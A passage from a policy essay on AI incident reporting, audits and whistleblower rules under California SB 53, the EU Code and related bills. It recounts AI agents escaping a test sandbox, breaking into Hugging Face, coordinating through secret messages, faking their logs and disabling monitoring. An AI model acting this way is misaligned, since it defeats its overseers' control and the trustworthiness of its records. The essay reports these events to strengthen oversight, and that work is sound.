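The Frontier Model Forum's *Information Sharing, Incident Reporting, and Incident Response for Frontier AI Risks* (2026) warns that short deadlines can produce unreliable reports if companies are expected to have found the cause by then. The concern is reasonable, although the Forum is an industry body whose members include OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. The EU Code addresses it by letting developers report quickly and explain later. They must send updates at least every four weeks until the incident is resolved, then have 60 days to explain the root cause and the chain of events.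 California requires only the date, a short description, the reasons the event qualifies and whether it involved internal use. Developers may add to the report later but don't have to.

### Four hard cases

Each of these cases could happen to Merrick. The answers for the EU assume that the Code covers the model in question.

| Case | California SB 53 | EU Code |
|---|---|---|
| A thief copies the model's weights, and nobody is hurt | No report | Report within 5 days |
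| The model deceives Merrick during a test | No report if Merrick designed the test to provoke deception; otherwise only if it shows materially increased catastrophic risk | Probably no incident report, since it harmed nobody |
| The model leaves its test environment, and staff stop it before it reaches anyone else's computers | Probably no report, unless it also deceived Merrick and showed that increased risk | Report if it copied out its own weights; otherwise unclear |
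| One fault does a little harm to millions of people | No report | Depends on whether the harm counts as serious |

The most worrying gap in California's law is that a developer has to report stolen model weights only after someone has been hurt, and only if it connects the injury to the theft. A thief could remove the model's safeguards and use it for years. By the time the developer had to report the theft, officials would have lost their best chance to warn likely targets.

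The exemption for tests designed to provoke deception makes more sense. Developers run such tests constantly, and a duty to report each one that provokes deception would discourage them from running more. The results belong in the test reports that developers already have to make.

In the last case, suppose that a fault in Merrick's model leads banks to overcharge 3 million borrowers by $400 each. The total, $1.2 billion, exceeds California's threshold for damage. But misreading a document is not one of the three kinds of conduct in the definition of catastrophic risk, so Merrick doesn't have to report it. In the EU, each borrower's loss may be too small to count as serious. The AI Act's separate rule on "widespread infringement" of people's collective interests applies to providers of high-risk systems, such as the company that sells the loan software, and not to Merrick.

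Bommasani and colleagues had recommended something broader to California than SB 53's incident reports, which are better suited to disasters. They proposed a system of adverse event reporting, a term from medicine, to track the harm that models do once people are using them. They expected that existing regulators could handle many of the problems it uncovered.

### The break-in at Hugging Face

In July 2026 the model-hosting company Hugging Face discovered that someone had broken into its systems. On 16 July it announced that the attack had been unusually automated, with more than 17,000 actions. *How OpenAI Lost Control of an AI Model* (Booth, 2026) states that Hugging Face reported the attack to the police before it knew who was responsible. On 21 July OpenAI revealed that its own models had carried out the attack.

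OpenAI had been testing its models' hacking skills, with some safeguards switched off to measure their full ability. The models worked as agents in an environment that was supposed to be cut off from the internet. In its technical report, OpenAI says that the agents got around the controls isolating them and broke into both its own research infrastructure and Hugging Face's systems. It attributes much of the activity to an unreleased research model and the rest to GPT-5.6 Sol. The agents were looking for ways to do better on the test, not trying to cause damage.

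METR and another research organisation, Redwood Research, investigated with OpenAI's permission. They found that about 1,200 agents had discovered a shared message board and that about 700 had joined the attack. According to Mission Local, a San Francisco news site, they could examine only the 18 days from 26 June to 13 July, although OpenAI had noticed irregular activity in May. They also agreed not to assess how well OpenAI's safeguards had worked or how well it had handled the incident, which are two of the main things an aviation accident investigator would try to find out.

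Members of Congress demanded records from OpenAI but got little. Rob Bonta, California's attorney general, opened an investigation, and on 16 November the state sued the company, alleging that the attack was a foreseeable result of inadequate safeguards, according to the Los Angeles Times.

### Whether California law required a report

On 10 August, Jonathan Snow, a deputy director at Cal OES, told an Assembly hearing that the break-in "did not meet the threshold" for a report under SB 53. The office of Assemblymember Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, who chaired the hearing, considers it unclear whether any incident in the past year met it. Nobody died or was injured, which rules out the first and third categories in the statute, and the harm was far too small for the second. The disagreement is about the fourth category, on deception.

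Mission Local reports that the agents left secret messages for one another and faked parts of their own activity logs, which is some evidence of deception. The statute excludes evaluations designed to elicit deception, but OpenAI designed this one to measure hacking ability, so the exclusion probably does not apply. KQED's *How OpenAI’s Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law* says that the law expressly excludes the kind of evaluation OpenAI was running, but the statute's wording is narrower than that.

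It is harder to say whether the deception showed "materially increased catastrophic risk". The agents carried out a cyberattack without human oversight and evaded their developer's control, and the definition lists both among its three kinds of conduct. Agents that can do this to a technology company might also be able to do it to a hospital or a power grid. OpenAI could reply that the agents were after test answers and that nothing suggested a risk to more than 50 people. Both arguments are reasonable, and no court has considered them. Under SB 53, the developer is the first to decide which is right.

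OpenAI told Bloomberg that it had been in touch with law enforcement and other authorities, so some officials knew. But the public found out because the victim noticed the attack and published an account, not because of any reporting duty. Anthropic and Meta then disclosed incidents of their own. Reuters later linked OpenAI's agents to the hijacking of a German website in May, which OpenAI had not disclosed. If Hugging Face's security team had been less capable, all of this might have come out much later.

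### What AB 1 would change

AB 1, Bauer-Kahan's bill to strengthen SB 53, would require developers to report loss-of-control incidents as a category, according to Lost Coast Outpost's *What Counts as Catastrophic Risk?* (2026). It would also lower the threshold for catastrophic risk from 50 deaths or serious injuries to one, and let a state agency shut down models in an emergency.

Most of the attention has gone to the lower threshold, which is the subject of La's (2026) headline, *Is one death from AI too many?* On its own, the lower threshold would not clearly have covered the Hugging Face case, because nobody was hurt. But it would also affect the deception category, which depends on the definition of catastrophic risk. Under AB 1, an agent that faked its logs might be reportable if the faking showed a materially higher risk of seriously injuring one person, which is much easier to establish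 than a risk to 50.

The new category would cover the Hugging Face case directly, but it needs a careful definition because an agent that deletes the wrong folder has also, in a sense, escaped its user's control, and incidents like that may happen thousands of times a day. A workable definition might cover any model that gains access to a computer system its developer did not authorise it to use. This would exclude the deleted folder and include the Hugging Face break-in. It would also include the case in which Merrick's model got out and staff caught it in time, if the model had reached another of Merrick's own systems.

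OpenAI lobbied against SB 53 in 2025, but in August 2026 it asked California to go further and make developers monitor their models during training and testing for serious incidents, such as breaking into computer systems. *OpenAI asks for more regulation from California after its own cybersecurity incidents* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026) reports one expert's suspicion that this would also help OpenAI by hindering smaller competitors. The expert may be right, since OpenAI says its own new safeguards have caused great cost and delay. The proposal is still a good one, because California's deadline runs from the day a developer discovers an incident, and a company that does not monitor its test environments will discover and have to report fewer of them.

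### The European inquiries

Under the EU's Code, developers should report serious cybersecurity breaches like this break-in to the AI Office within five days. But OpenAI could argue that its research model was exempt, because the AI Act's definition of a general-purpose model excludes models used for research or development before they are put on the market. The argument would be weaker for GPT-5.6 Sol if that model was already on sale in the EU. The AI Office also had no power to enforce these rules until 2 August, after the break-in.

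The Next Web, citing Euronews, reported that by mid-October the European Commission had asked both OpenAI and Anthropic how they contain and test their models. Bloomberg reported on 4 December that the Commission planned to open formal investigations of both companies as early as that month. Some lawyers argue that the Act's research exemption covers this kind of testing. If they are right, the EU has a better definition of an incident than California but cannot apply it to the models most likely to cause one.

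### How aviation learns from near misses

In the autumn of 1974, a United Airlines crew approaching Dulles airport near Washington misunderstood their instructions, descended too early and narrowly missed a mountain. The airline warned its own pilots, but there was no system for warning pilots at other airlines. About six weeks later, a TWA crew made the same mistake and hit the mountain, killing all 92 people on board.

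The United States set up the Aviation Safety Reporting System in 1976. The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which regulates flying, pays for it, but NASA runs it. A pilot, air traffic controller, mechanic or flight attendant fills in a form describing what happened, the aircraft, the weather, what contributed to the problem and how they recovered. Their name and contact details go on a separate strip. NASA's analysts may phone with questions. They then date-stamp the strip and return it to the sender. They remove identifying details from the report, add it to a public database and send out warnings about urgent hazards.

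The stamped strip can protect a pilot from punishment by the FAA. If the FAA learns from another source that a pilot broke a rule, it can still record the violation, but it will not fine the pilot or suspend their licence if they filed a report within ten days. This applies only if the violation was inadvertent and the pilot has no other violation on record in the past five years. The protection does not cover crimes, accidents or a lack of competence. The FAA also cannot use the report as evidence against its author, except in cases of crimes and accidents.

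Voluntary reporting to NASA works partly because NASA cannot punish anyone. Wei and Heim found that few reporting systems achieve both learning and accountability, because people do not volunteer their mistakes to an agency that may fine them. The FAA has at least eight voluntary programmes for different groups of aviation workers, and enforces its rules separately.

AI incident reporting has only parts of this arrangement. In California, incident reports go to a state emergency office and are exempt from public records requests. But the office may share them with other state bodies, and the law gives developers and their staff no immunity. The recitals in Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter* of the EU Code state that reporting a serious incident "is not an admission of wrongdoing", which is much weaker than a promise not to penalise. In *Serious incident reporting under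 the EU AI Act*, the law firm act legal doubts whether even this will hold in practice.

Immunity may also be a weaker incentive for an AI developer than for a pilot. The FAA can spare a pilot from losing a licence, and with it a livelihood, but AI engineers don't need a licence to work. Developers probably worry more about lawsuits and alarmed customers, which a regulator can do little about, than about a fine of up to $1 million. Confidentiality and protection for individual employees who report may therefore be better incentives than immunity.

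Aviation also has an independent accident investigator with legal powers, whereas METR and Redwood had to negotiate for access. Thousands of crews fly the same types of aircraft, so one crew's warning is useful to many others, but AI companies keep the details of their models secret from one another. The nearest substitute in AI is an agreement, signed by the Frontier Model Forum's six members in March 2025, to share information about vulnerabilities, threats and dangerous capabilities. The Forum says this has led to concrete safety improvements, but it is still exploring how to share the information with governments.

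Aviation's example supports two separate reporting channels. Developers should have to report harm, stolen weights and unauthorised access to computer systems. A voluntary, confidential system run by a body that cannot impose penalties would probably collect more reports of other near misses and hazards than a mandatory one.

### Why a count of incidents can mislead

Suppose Merrick reports 6 incidents in one quarter and 12 in the next. If its agents worked for 2 million hours in the first quarter and 6 million in the second, the rate fell from 3 incidents per million hours to 2, even though the number of incidents doubled.

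Now suppose that Merrick also improved its monitoring, so that it caught 25% of incidents in the first quarter and 50% in the second. The true number of incidents was then 24 in both quarters, and the true rate fell from 12 per million hours to 4. A regulator that saw only the reports would penalise Merrick even though its models and monitoring had both improved greatly.

Airlines routinely report flights and flying hours, so aviation regulators can calculate incident rates. No AI law requires a comparable figure. A developer should report how many hours its agents worked, counting internal tests separately from customer use, and what share of that work it monitored. It could stage incidents to estimate how many its monitors miss. If Merrick staged 40 incidents and its monitors caught 10, they would probably be missing about three-quarters of similar real incidents.

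Ranking companies by their annual incident totals would also mean very little when those totals are small. By chance alone, a developer that averages two reportable incidents a year would have none in about one year out of seven, and four or more in about one year out of seven.

This is a strong objection to league tables but not to incident reports. Regulators would have learned from a single OpenAI report about the break-in that agents could escape a test environment and coordinate an attack, regardless of how many hours the agents had worked. Rates become important for frequent, minor harms, where a single case reveals little.

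Cal OES does not appear to have published any figures on the reports it has received. From 1 January 2027 it must send the legislature and the governor a yearly report with anonymised totals. If the first total is zero, it will be hard to know why. Bauer-Kahan said at the August hearing that it was unclear whether any company was complying with SB 53.

### Whether companies can define incidents away

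The present wording gives a developer that would rather not report a lot of discretion. Merrick's lawyers could describe a break-out as "unexpected tool use" and conclude, perhaps sincerely, that it did not materially increase catastrophic risk. Before the state laws took effect, companies differed in how much they disclosed about their procedures. Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Serious Incident Reporting Government Notifications* (2025) describes OpenAI's formal plans for responding to AI safety incidents, but the institute found no information about a framework for reporting serious incidents at Google DeepMind.

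The Frontier Model Forum wants incidents defined narrowly, with concrete thresholds, and near misses shared voluntarily. It argues that broad definitions produce so many reports that officials miss the serious ones, and that vague definitions lead companies to report inconsistently. It is right about vagueness, and SB 53 has this problem as it stands. But a definition can be precise without being narrow. "The model accessed a computer system without authorisation" is more precise than "materially increased catastrophic risk", and it covers more incidents. Whether the receiving office could handle the extra reports depends on its staff.

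The Forum published its advice in May 2026, before the break-in became public. By its reasoning, sharing information about the irregular activity that OpenAI noticed that month would probably have been voluntary. Two months later the agents were inside another company's systems, which is a good reason to require developers to report at least some near misses.

Regulators can also check a developer's reports against other people's. SB 53 already lets members of the public report critical safety incidents, so Hugging Face could have filed a report itself. Wei and Heim cite a study that estimated 91% of collisions between wildlife and commercial aircraft were reported to the FAA. Most of the reports came through one central system, but at least ten others contributed.

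Regulators can estimate how many incidents a developer leaves out by comparing its reports with those from other people. Suppose a developer reports 20 incidents, its customers and victims report 10, and 5 are on both lists. The developer has reported half of the incidents that others reported. If it reports the same share of all incidents, the true total is about 40. This estimate assumes that the two lists are independent. They probably aren't quite, because the most obvious incidents tend to appear on both, and in that case the true total is higher. The method also fails for incidents that nobody outside the developer could notice, such as an agent breaking into the developer's own research computers.

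## Checking that reports are true and complete

Comparing lists of incidents can show that a developer left some out, but only if someone outside the company noticed them. Nobody outside the company observes most of what developers report, including their test results. The fourth premise of the case for reporting was partly that the law can get developers to report truthfully. Whether the law can do this depends on how a report goes wrong.

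Suppose Merrick's framework calls for stronger safeguards once a model can complete 20% of its network break-in exercises, and its newest model can complete 31%. If Merrick invents a score of 12%, it has made a false statement. If it reports an early run that scored 12% but leaves out a later one that scored 31%, the report is true but has an omission. If Merrick reports 12% because a broken tool spoiled most of the attempts and nobody noticed, it has made an honest mistake.

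A developer could also file a wrong report without knowing it because its own models have interfered with monitoring. According to Boone (2026), in *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack*, OpenAI disclosed in October that agents working inside the company had been able to suppress monitoring alerts and disable monitoring.

| Check | False statement | Omission | Honest mistake |
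|---|---|---|---|
| Fines | Deter it if discovery is likely | Deter it where the law clearly requires the missing item | Encourage care, at most |
| Demands for records | Expose it if the records contradict the report | Expose it if officials know what to ask for | Seldom help |
| Officials' own tests of the model | Expose false claims about its abilities | Can reveal an unreported ability | Offer the best chance of finding it |
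| Audits of procedure | Expose it if the records contradict the report | Expose a skipped step, but not a result that no rule required | Seldom help |
| Evaluators inside the company | Offer a good chance | Offer the best chance, if they can see abandoned runs | Help if they run their own tests |
| Whistleblowers | Help if several people know | Help if several people know | Cannot help if nobody knows |

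### What fines can deter

SB 53's ban on misleading statements covers what a large developer says about catastrophic risk and about complying with its own framework. The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) does not excuse an unreasonable statement just because it was made in good faith, so a careless mistake could still break the law. Only the attorney general can sue for the penalty, which is up to $1 million per violation and applies only to large frontier developers. A smaller developer that hid a critical safety incident would break the law but face no fine under it.

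The maximum fine for one violation is $1 million, which is 0.2% of yearly revenue for a company just above the $500 million threshold. If Merrick takes in $20 billion a year, it brings in $1 million every 26 minutes. The EU's maximum fine of 3% of worldwide turnover would cost it $600 million.

A developer can expect to profit from concealment when the gain is larger than the fine multiplied by the chance of detection. Suppose that hiding the 31% score saves Merrick $50 million in delays and lawsuits, and that it keeps this gain even if caught. Suppose also that the chance of detection is 10% and that a court would find one violation.

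| Maximum fine | Expected fine | Chance of detection needed to make concealment unprofitable |
|---|---|---|
| $1 million (SB 53) | $100,000 | Impossible, even at 100% |
| $10 million (an earlier version of SB 53) | $1 million | Impossible, even at 100% |
| $600 million (EU) | $60 million | About 8% |

Doubling the fine raises the expected fine as much as doubling the chance of detection does, but the chance cannot go above 100%. The size of the fine matters most in California, where on these figures Merrick would profit from concealment even if the state caught it every time. In the EU the chance of detection matters more, but the European Commission would rarely impose the maximum fine. If the likely fine were $60 million, the Commission would have to catch Merrick 83% of the time to remove the profit from concealment.

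California's position is somewhat better than the table suggests. SB 53 does not say how to count violations, so a court might find dozens in one misleading report. Being caught also costs a developer money beyond any statutory fine, and that alone makes better detection worth having. If Merrick would lose another $400 million in customers and lawsuits, a 12.5% chance of detection would be enough to deter it, even with a $1 million fine.

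### What the EU can demand and test

In their Carnegie Endowment report on SB 53, Ziosi and colleagues describe the law's approach as "trust but verify". Companies design their own safety practices and disclose the evidence, and government bodies check the claims. SB 53 does much more to support company disclosure than government checking, and it gives no state body a right to test a model.

Under Article 91 of the EU's AI Act, the Commission can demand documents and information from a developer. If the answers are insufficient, or if the Commission wants to investigate a severe risk, Article 92 lets it evaluate the model or appoint independent experts to do so, with access to the model and its source code. A developer that refuses access, or that intentionally or negligently gives incorrect, incomplete or misleading information, can be fined as heavily as one that breaks its main duties.

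Officials could ask Merrick for the score from every run. Merrick could no longer say it had thought the later run was irrelevant, so it would have to reveal the 31% or lie in answer to a direct question. If the cause was a broken tool, Merrick would have no better score to reveal, and the Commission's experts would have to repeat the exercises to find the mistake. To use either power, officials need a reason to look and people who can do the work.

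Developers that follow the EU Code also commit to having outside evaluators assess new models in the higher tier, unless a model is about as safe as an earlier one. This gives officials a second opinion without having to investigate. But the developer chooses the evaluators, which may matter more than how skilled they are.

### Two accusations against OpenAI

When OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex on 5 February 2026, Fortune (2026) reported that it was the company's first model to reach the "high" cybersecurity level in its framework. Five days later, Fortune reported that according to the Midas Project, a watchdog group, the framework required special safeguards at that level against a model deceiving people, sabotaging safety research or hiding its abilities. OpenAI had apparently released the model without them, which would break both the framework and SB 53.

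OpenAI replied that the group had misread the framework and that a high cybersecurity rating did not by itself trigger the safeguards. It conceded that the wording was "ambiguous" and said it had tried to clarify it in the safety report released with the model. The attorney general does not appear to have brought a case over the allegation.

The dispute shows how hard it is to enforce rules that a company writes for itself. SB 53's good-faith exemption covers statements, not failures to follow a framework, so OpenAI could not have relied on it to excuse the missing safeguards. But the state would have had to prove what an ambiguous sentence written by OpenAI required. A company should at least have to resolve such ambiguities in the framework before release, not in the report on the model.

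The second accusation did reach court, in California's suit over the Hugging Face break-in. In *It's the Golden State, not the Wild West*, the California Attorney General's Office (2026) alleges that OpenAI had inadequate safeguards and misled the public. According to Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026), the state claims a public nuisance and violations of the Unfair Competition Law, which prohibits unlawful, unfair or fraudulent business practices. That law applies whether or not the break-in was a critical safety incident.

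The complaint says that OpenAI acknowledged to investigators more than 80 incidents in which it lost control of agents during testing, but had publicly disclosed only 27. The investigators had subpoenaed OpenAI on 30 September. If the figures are right, they suggest that investigators with legal powers can learn much more than a company volunteers. They do not prove that OpenAI broke a reporting duty, since it may have had no duty to publish the rest.

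The state wants penalties of $2,500 for each violation by each of two defendants, the OpenAI Foundation and OpenAI Group. If a court counted 80 violations against each, the total would be only $400,000. But California courts have sometimes counted violations of this law by the number of people misled, and a million misled users would mean $2.5 billion for each defendant. The state also wants OpenAI to surrender any profits from the alleged violations, which would remove the gain from concealment.

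OpenAI's spokesperson told Boone that the suit appeared to single out OpenAI over a problem that every major AI lab had identified. The spokesperson also pointed to the detailed technical and independent reports the company had published. No court has ruled on the allegations.

### What Illinois's auditors will check

Illinois will require yearly audits starting in 2028, and the auditor's fee cannot depend on the findings. The auditor must report whether the developer substantially complied with the law's rules on frameworks and transparency reports, describe and explain any material deviations, and assess the developer's internal controls. The lead auditor must sign the report. Within 30 days, the developer must publish a summary and a redacted copy, and state officials can ask to see the full version.

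An Illinois auditor would probably catch Merrick's false statement, because the company's records would show 31% and its report 12%. The auditor would also notice if Merrick had skipped a test that its framework required. But if the framework did not say which run to report, Merrick might pass after leaving out the worse one. It might also pass despite using a broken tool, since it had run the test and published the result. A company with a weak framework could follow it fully and pass the audit even if its model were dangerous.

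California considered something similar, but the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53* (2025), an analysis of the bill, notes that legislators removed a requirement for independent audits starting in 2030. A federal discussion draft released in June 2026, the Great American AI Act, would go further than Illinois. The same committee's *SB 813* (2026) explains that licensed organisations would check large developers twice a year and judge both whether a framework was adequate and whether the company had followed it. This is a much better test, but auditors would need some idea of what an adequate framework is.

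### California's rules for auditors

In September 2026 California Governor Newsom signed SB 813, which provides for standards and for "independent verification organizations", and AB 1405, which creates a public registry of AI auditors. Neither law requires frontier developers to hire a verification organization or an auditor.

Under the July version of SB 813, a seven-member state commission would write minimum standards for whether an AI system complied with California law and advanced standards for whether it went well beyond compliance. The advanced standards would also cover whether the system's risks were appropriate for its purpose and the people it affected. Only auditors with proven expertise could become verification organisations and apply the advanced standards. Failing to meet a standard would not by itself make a company liable.

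The rules on auditor independence were in AB 1405. Its April 2025 version, described in the Senate Judiciary Committee's *AB 1405* (2025), barred auditors from knowingly misrepresenting anything material in a report, having any financial interest in a client beyond the fee, or taking a job with a client within 12 months of auditing it. It also required auditors to keep their supporting documents for ten years and let the public report misconduct to the state.

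The California Chamber of Commerce and three technology associations opposed AB 1405 partly because they considered AI auditing "virtually non-existent", with no comprehensive standards for audits or for auditors' conduct. The chamber also objected to SB 813, arguing that seven commissioners could not have the expertise to judge standards for every industry that uses AI. Both criticisms are fair, but acting on both would leave nobody to write the missing standards.

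In financial auditing, the legal requirement came before the standards, which is the opposite of the order these groups seem to want. In the 1930s, American law began requiring audited accounts from companies that sold shares to the public, but the accounting profession did not adopt a general set of auditing standards until 1948. A scandal in 1938 shows the danger of requiring audits before standards exist. McKesson & Robbins, a drug company with audited accounts, turned out to have invented about $19 million of its assets. Its auditors had checked the paperwork for inventory in warehouses without going to see whether the inventory existed. The profession soon made such visits a normal part of an audit.

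An auditor who reads Merrick's test report without running any tests is in much the same position. This is the best argument that audits can give false assurance, because customers and officials may take a clean report to mean that the model is safe. Illinois could easily reduce this danger by making auditors state on the first page that they did not test the model. Having them repeat a few tests, chosen without warning, would be better still.

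### Who chooses and pays the auditor

Johnson (2026), in *‘Evaluators’ are supposed to keep AI from killing us all. No pressure*, reports that more than 200 AI researchers and evaluators signed a letter in September calling for standards for independent evaluators. California is trying to solve conflicts of interest, among other problems. An auditor who depends on Merrick for next year's contract has a reason to be lenient, even if the fee is the same whatever the audit finds.

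An experiment in the Indian state of Gujarat, published by Duflo and colleagues in 2013, suggests that how auditors are chosen, paid and checked matters a great deal. Factories there normally chose and paid their own pollution auditors, who regularly reported emissions just below the legal limit when the true figures were higher. For a randomly chosen group of factories, the researchers assigned the auditors at random, paid them from a central fund and rechecked some of their readings. Those auditors reported far more truthfully, and the factories then cut their pollution. Rechecking would be harder for AI because a model's abilities are harder to measure than a chimney's emissions, but assigning auditors and paying them centrally would be no harder.

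Illinois lets each developer choose its auditor. Anthropic, which will have to hire one, has proposed that governments fund evaluators directly or arrange pooled funding, according to the committee. Anthropic's proposal would also let evaluators see the unredacted risk report, use the company's most capable models and publish any disagreement with its conclusions. Legislators should take up the funding proposal in particular, because it would make evaluators less dependent on any one client.

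### Evaluators inside the company

AB 1 would have the state assign evaluators to work inside large frontier developers. Assemblymember Rebecca Bauer-Kahan also wants developers to assess frontier models for catastrophic risk before using them internally. An evaluator who found staff using a new model without an assessment would then know that something was missing. The Governor of California has recommended independent testing and verification throughout training, development and deployment. According to Mowshowitz, the attorney general is co-sponsoring AB 1.

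The nearest precedent is the resident inspectors at American nuclear power plants. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) began stationing them in 1978, and extended the programme to all plants after the accident at Three Mile Island the next year. Most plants have at least two inspectors. They are government employees, and the NRC limits how long they stay at one site so that they do not grow too close to the staff. Operators must give them an office and the same immediate access to the plant as regular employees, and may not warn workers that an inspector is coming.

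An evaluator with similar access to Merrick could see the 31% run before anyone decided whether to report it. The evidence is on computers, so access to the building would not be enough. The evaluator would need to be able to read test records, training logs and internal discussions without asking Merrick to select them.

Resident inspectors can still miss things. In 2002 workers at the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio discovered that leaking acid had eaten a football-sized hole in the steel lid of the reactor vessel, leaving only a thin inner lining to hold back the pressure. The damage had built up over years, even though the plant had resident inspectors. The operator later admitted that employees had knowingly misled the NRC in 2001 about earlier inspections of the lid, and in 2006 it agreed to pay $28 million. So the government needed a penalty for lying even at a plant where its own inspectors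 worked every day.

Nuclear inspectors can also check readings against a reactor's licence, which sets limits on temperature, pressure and much else. AI evaluators would lack this advantage, because the most specific limits at Merrick would often be the ones Merrick had written. Embedded evaluators would still be useful for checking reports, though at first they would be better at finding concealed results than at judging whether a result was acceptable.

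### Whether whistleblower protection reaches the right people

Concealment usually requires several people to keep quiet. If 20 people at Merrick know about the missing run, and each independently has a 5% chance of reporting it, the chance that at least one does is 64%. If only four of them feel safe enough to consider reporting it, the chance falls to 19%. The real chances would differ because colleagues influence one another, but who is protected clearly matters.

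SB 53's special whistleblower protection covers only employees responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents. They can report a specific and substantial danger from a catastrophic risk, or a breach of the law, to the attorney general, a federal authority or certain people inside the company. Cal OES, which receives the incident reports, is not on that list. If an employee shows that reporting contributed to a punishment such as dismissal, the company has to prove by "clear and convincing evidence" that it would have done the same anyway.

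Large developers must also let these employees report concerns anonymously inside the company, send them monthly updates, and tell directors about the reports every quarter. This could catch honest mistakes as well as misconduct, since an engineer who suspects that a tool is broken may be more willing to tell the company than the attorney general.

Winshell (2025), in *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections*, criticises late amendments that narrowed who qualified and weakened safeguards. One change to the bill removed contractors, some of whom developers may hire to test their models. "Illusion" is too strong, because an older California law already protects other employees who report that their employer has broken the law. That law would probably protect a Merrick programmer who told the attorney general about the false 12% score.

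The gap is in protection for warnings about dangers that break no law. Suppose the same programmer learned, before any report on a new model was due, that the model could disable its monitors. Unless managing such risks was part of the programmer's job, neither law would clearly protect a warning to the state. Illinois protects good-faith disclosures of any violation of its act without listing who may receive them, so it might protect a disclosure to the press, but only of a violation. EU whistleblowing law covers contractors and the self-employed, though many people who build frontier models work under American contracts. AB 1 would strengthen California's protection. The most useful change would be to protect everyone who works on a frontier model, including contractors, and to let them report a serious danger without first having to decide whether it is illegal.

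## Confidential reports, public disclosure and legal limits

Auditors, evaluators and whistleblowers help officials check whether reports are true, but they also spread a developer's private information to more people. The sixth premise of the case for mandatory reporting is that its benefits outweigh its harms, and much of the harm depends on who sees the information. A notice that Merrick has begun a training run does little harm if only one official reads it, but publishing it could start a race between developers.

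### Who should see what

A sensible default is to give each report to everyone who could act on it, except those who could do more harm than good with it. In the table, the lead regulator is the body that receives developers' reports. Vetted researchers are outside experts whom an authority has checked for independence and data security.

| Report | Who should see all of it | What others should see | Why |
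|---|---|---|---|
| Training data | Lead regulator, under secure conditions | Public: sources, dates and domain names. Authors: a yes-or-no search | Authors need to look for their own work, but rivals want the mix of sources |
| Test results | Lead regulator | Public: scores and conclusions. Vetted researchers: methods. Security agencies: anything on weapons or hacking | Outside experts can spot a weak test, but published questions can leak into training data |
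| Products built on a model | Lead regulator and the regulators of each sector | Public: totals by industry | A fault can cross sectors, but a full list would help rivals and attackers |
| Start of a training run | A few officials at the lead regulator | Public: date and compute, after release | Rivals could time their own releases |
| Internal use | Lead regulator and security agencies | Public: general figures, after a delay | Officials may need to act before release, but current figures could fuel a race |
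| Incidents | Lead regulator and any agency that must respond | Other developers: how it happened, without names. Public: a short account once the danger has passed | Other companies may have the same weakness |

Under the EU's Digital Services Act, a national regulator checks that researchers who want data from the largest online platforms are independent of commercial interests and can keep the data secure. The platforms must then give approved researchers access. The same procedure could give researchers access to developers' test methods, which few regulators have the staff to judge alone.

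### Ways to keep a report partly secret

California's SB 53 lets a developer redact, or remove, parts of a document before publishing it, without an official's approval. The developer must describe what kind of information it removed and why, as far as it can without revealing that information.

Oregon's experience suggests that companies will use such a rule freely. A 2018 law there requires drug companies to report steep price rises to a state department, which posts the reports online but withholds trade secrets unless the public interest requires disclosure. Companies had made 4,865 trade-secret claims in 1,112 reports by May 2020, according to *Pharmaceutical Research and Manufacturers of America v. Stolfi* (2025), a ruling by the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states. The industry's association put the total above 10,500 by December 2023. Oregon had not published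 any information that companies had claimed as trade secrets.

American investment managers face a stricter rule. They report their holdings to the Securities and Exchange Commission every quarter, and the holdings become public unless the commission grants a manager's request for an exemption. An AI law could similarly require Merrick to get an official's approval before redacting a test score.

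An **exemption from public-records law** matters because American states let anyone request documents the government holds. Without an exemption, a competitor could get Merrick's confidential report by asking for it. SB 53 exempts incident reports, summaries of internal risks and whistleblower reports. The exemption has no end date, so it will still cover an incident report after people stop using the model.

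**A secure reading room** lets officials or researchers read documents on computers with no internet connection and leave with only their notes. The developer keeps the documents, so there is no second copy that could be stolen. But working this way is slow, and comparing several companies is hard when their records are in different buildings.

**Delayed publication** suits facts that quickly lose their commercial value. Rivals gain little from knowing Merrick's January start date once the model goes on sale in July. The law should set the length of the delay in advance, because officials left to judge when publication is safe have little reason to publish at all.

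**Sharing between authorities** is the weakest part of SB 53. Its text, as reproduced by the legal database Counsel Stack, lets the attorney general or the Office of Emergency Services pass incident and whistleblower reports to the legislature, the governor, state agencies and the federal government. They must first "strongly consider" the risks to trade secrets and security. The clause doesn't mention summaries of internal risks, other states or foreign governments. If Merrick's summary warned that an unreleased model could attack hospital networks, the clause would give the office no express power to tell the federal cybersecurity agency or Britain's AI Security Institute. Drug regulators have dealt with this problem through a confidentiality arrangement, which has let the FDA and its European counterpart exchange unpublished information about medicines since 2003.

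### Trade secrets

A trade secret is information that is valuable because competitors don't have it and that its owner takes reasonable steps to protect. Developers worry about leaks, but they also make a constitutional argument. The Fifth Amendment bars the government from taking private property for public use without compensation, and in *Ruckelshaus v. Monsanto* (1984), a case about pesticide data, the Supreme Court held that trade secrets can be property. Monsanto had a claim over data it submitted while the law promised confidentiality, but not over data it submitted knowing that the government might disclose it. A reporting law should therefore state from the start who will see each item. If California promised a developer secrecy and later disclosed its trade secrets, the state might have to compensate the developer.

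xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, made this argument when it sued California on 29 December 2025 over AB 2013, which requires public summaries of training data. According to Bloomberg Government's *xAI Sues California Attorney General Over Training Data Law* (2025), the complaint calls the law a "trade-secrets-destroying disclosure regime". In March 2026 a federal judge, Jesus Bernal, declined to block the law while the case continues. Tech Newsday's *Judge rejects xAI bid to block California AI training data transparency law* reports that Bernal accepted that training data could in theory be a trade secret. But xAI had not shown that its datasets or methods were uniquely sensitive compared with its competitors'.

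Sokhansanj (2026), in *xAI’s Challenge to California’s AI Training Data Transparency Law (AB2013)*, sees one point in xAI's favour. The law covers models released since 2022, including those released before the law existed, when a company could more reasonably expect to keep its data secret. However, OpenAI and Anthropic posted their statements without apparent difficulty. If California accepts statements as general as OpenAI's, it will be hard for xAI to show that the law forces disclosure of anything valuable, or for California to show that the law achieves much.

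Confidential reports are easier to defend than public disclosure. Sokhansanj describes SB 53's redactions as a safety valve that reduces the risk of a successful claim. In the Oregon case, the Ninth Circuit rejected the drug companies' argument that the state would commit an unconstitutional taking whenever it used its power to publish trade secrets in the public interest. Judge Carlos Bea dissented on other points but agreed on this one because Oregon's trade-secret law had long contained a public-interest exception.

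### A target for spies

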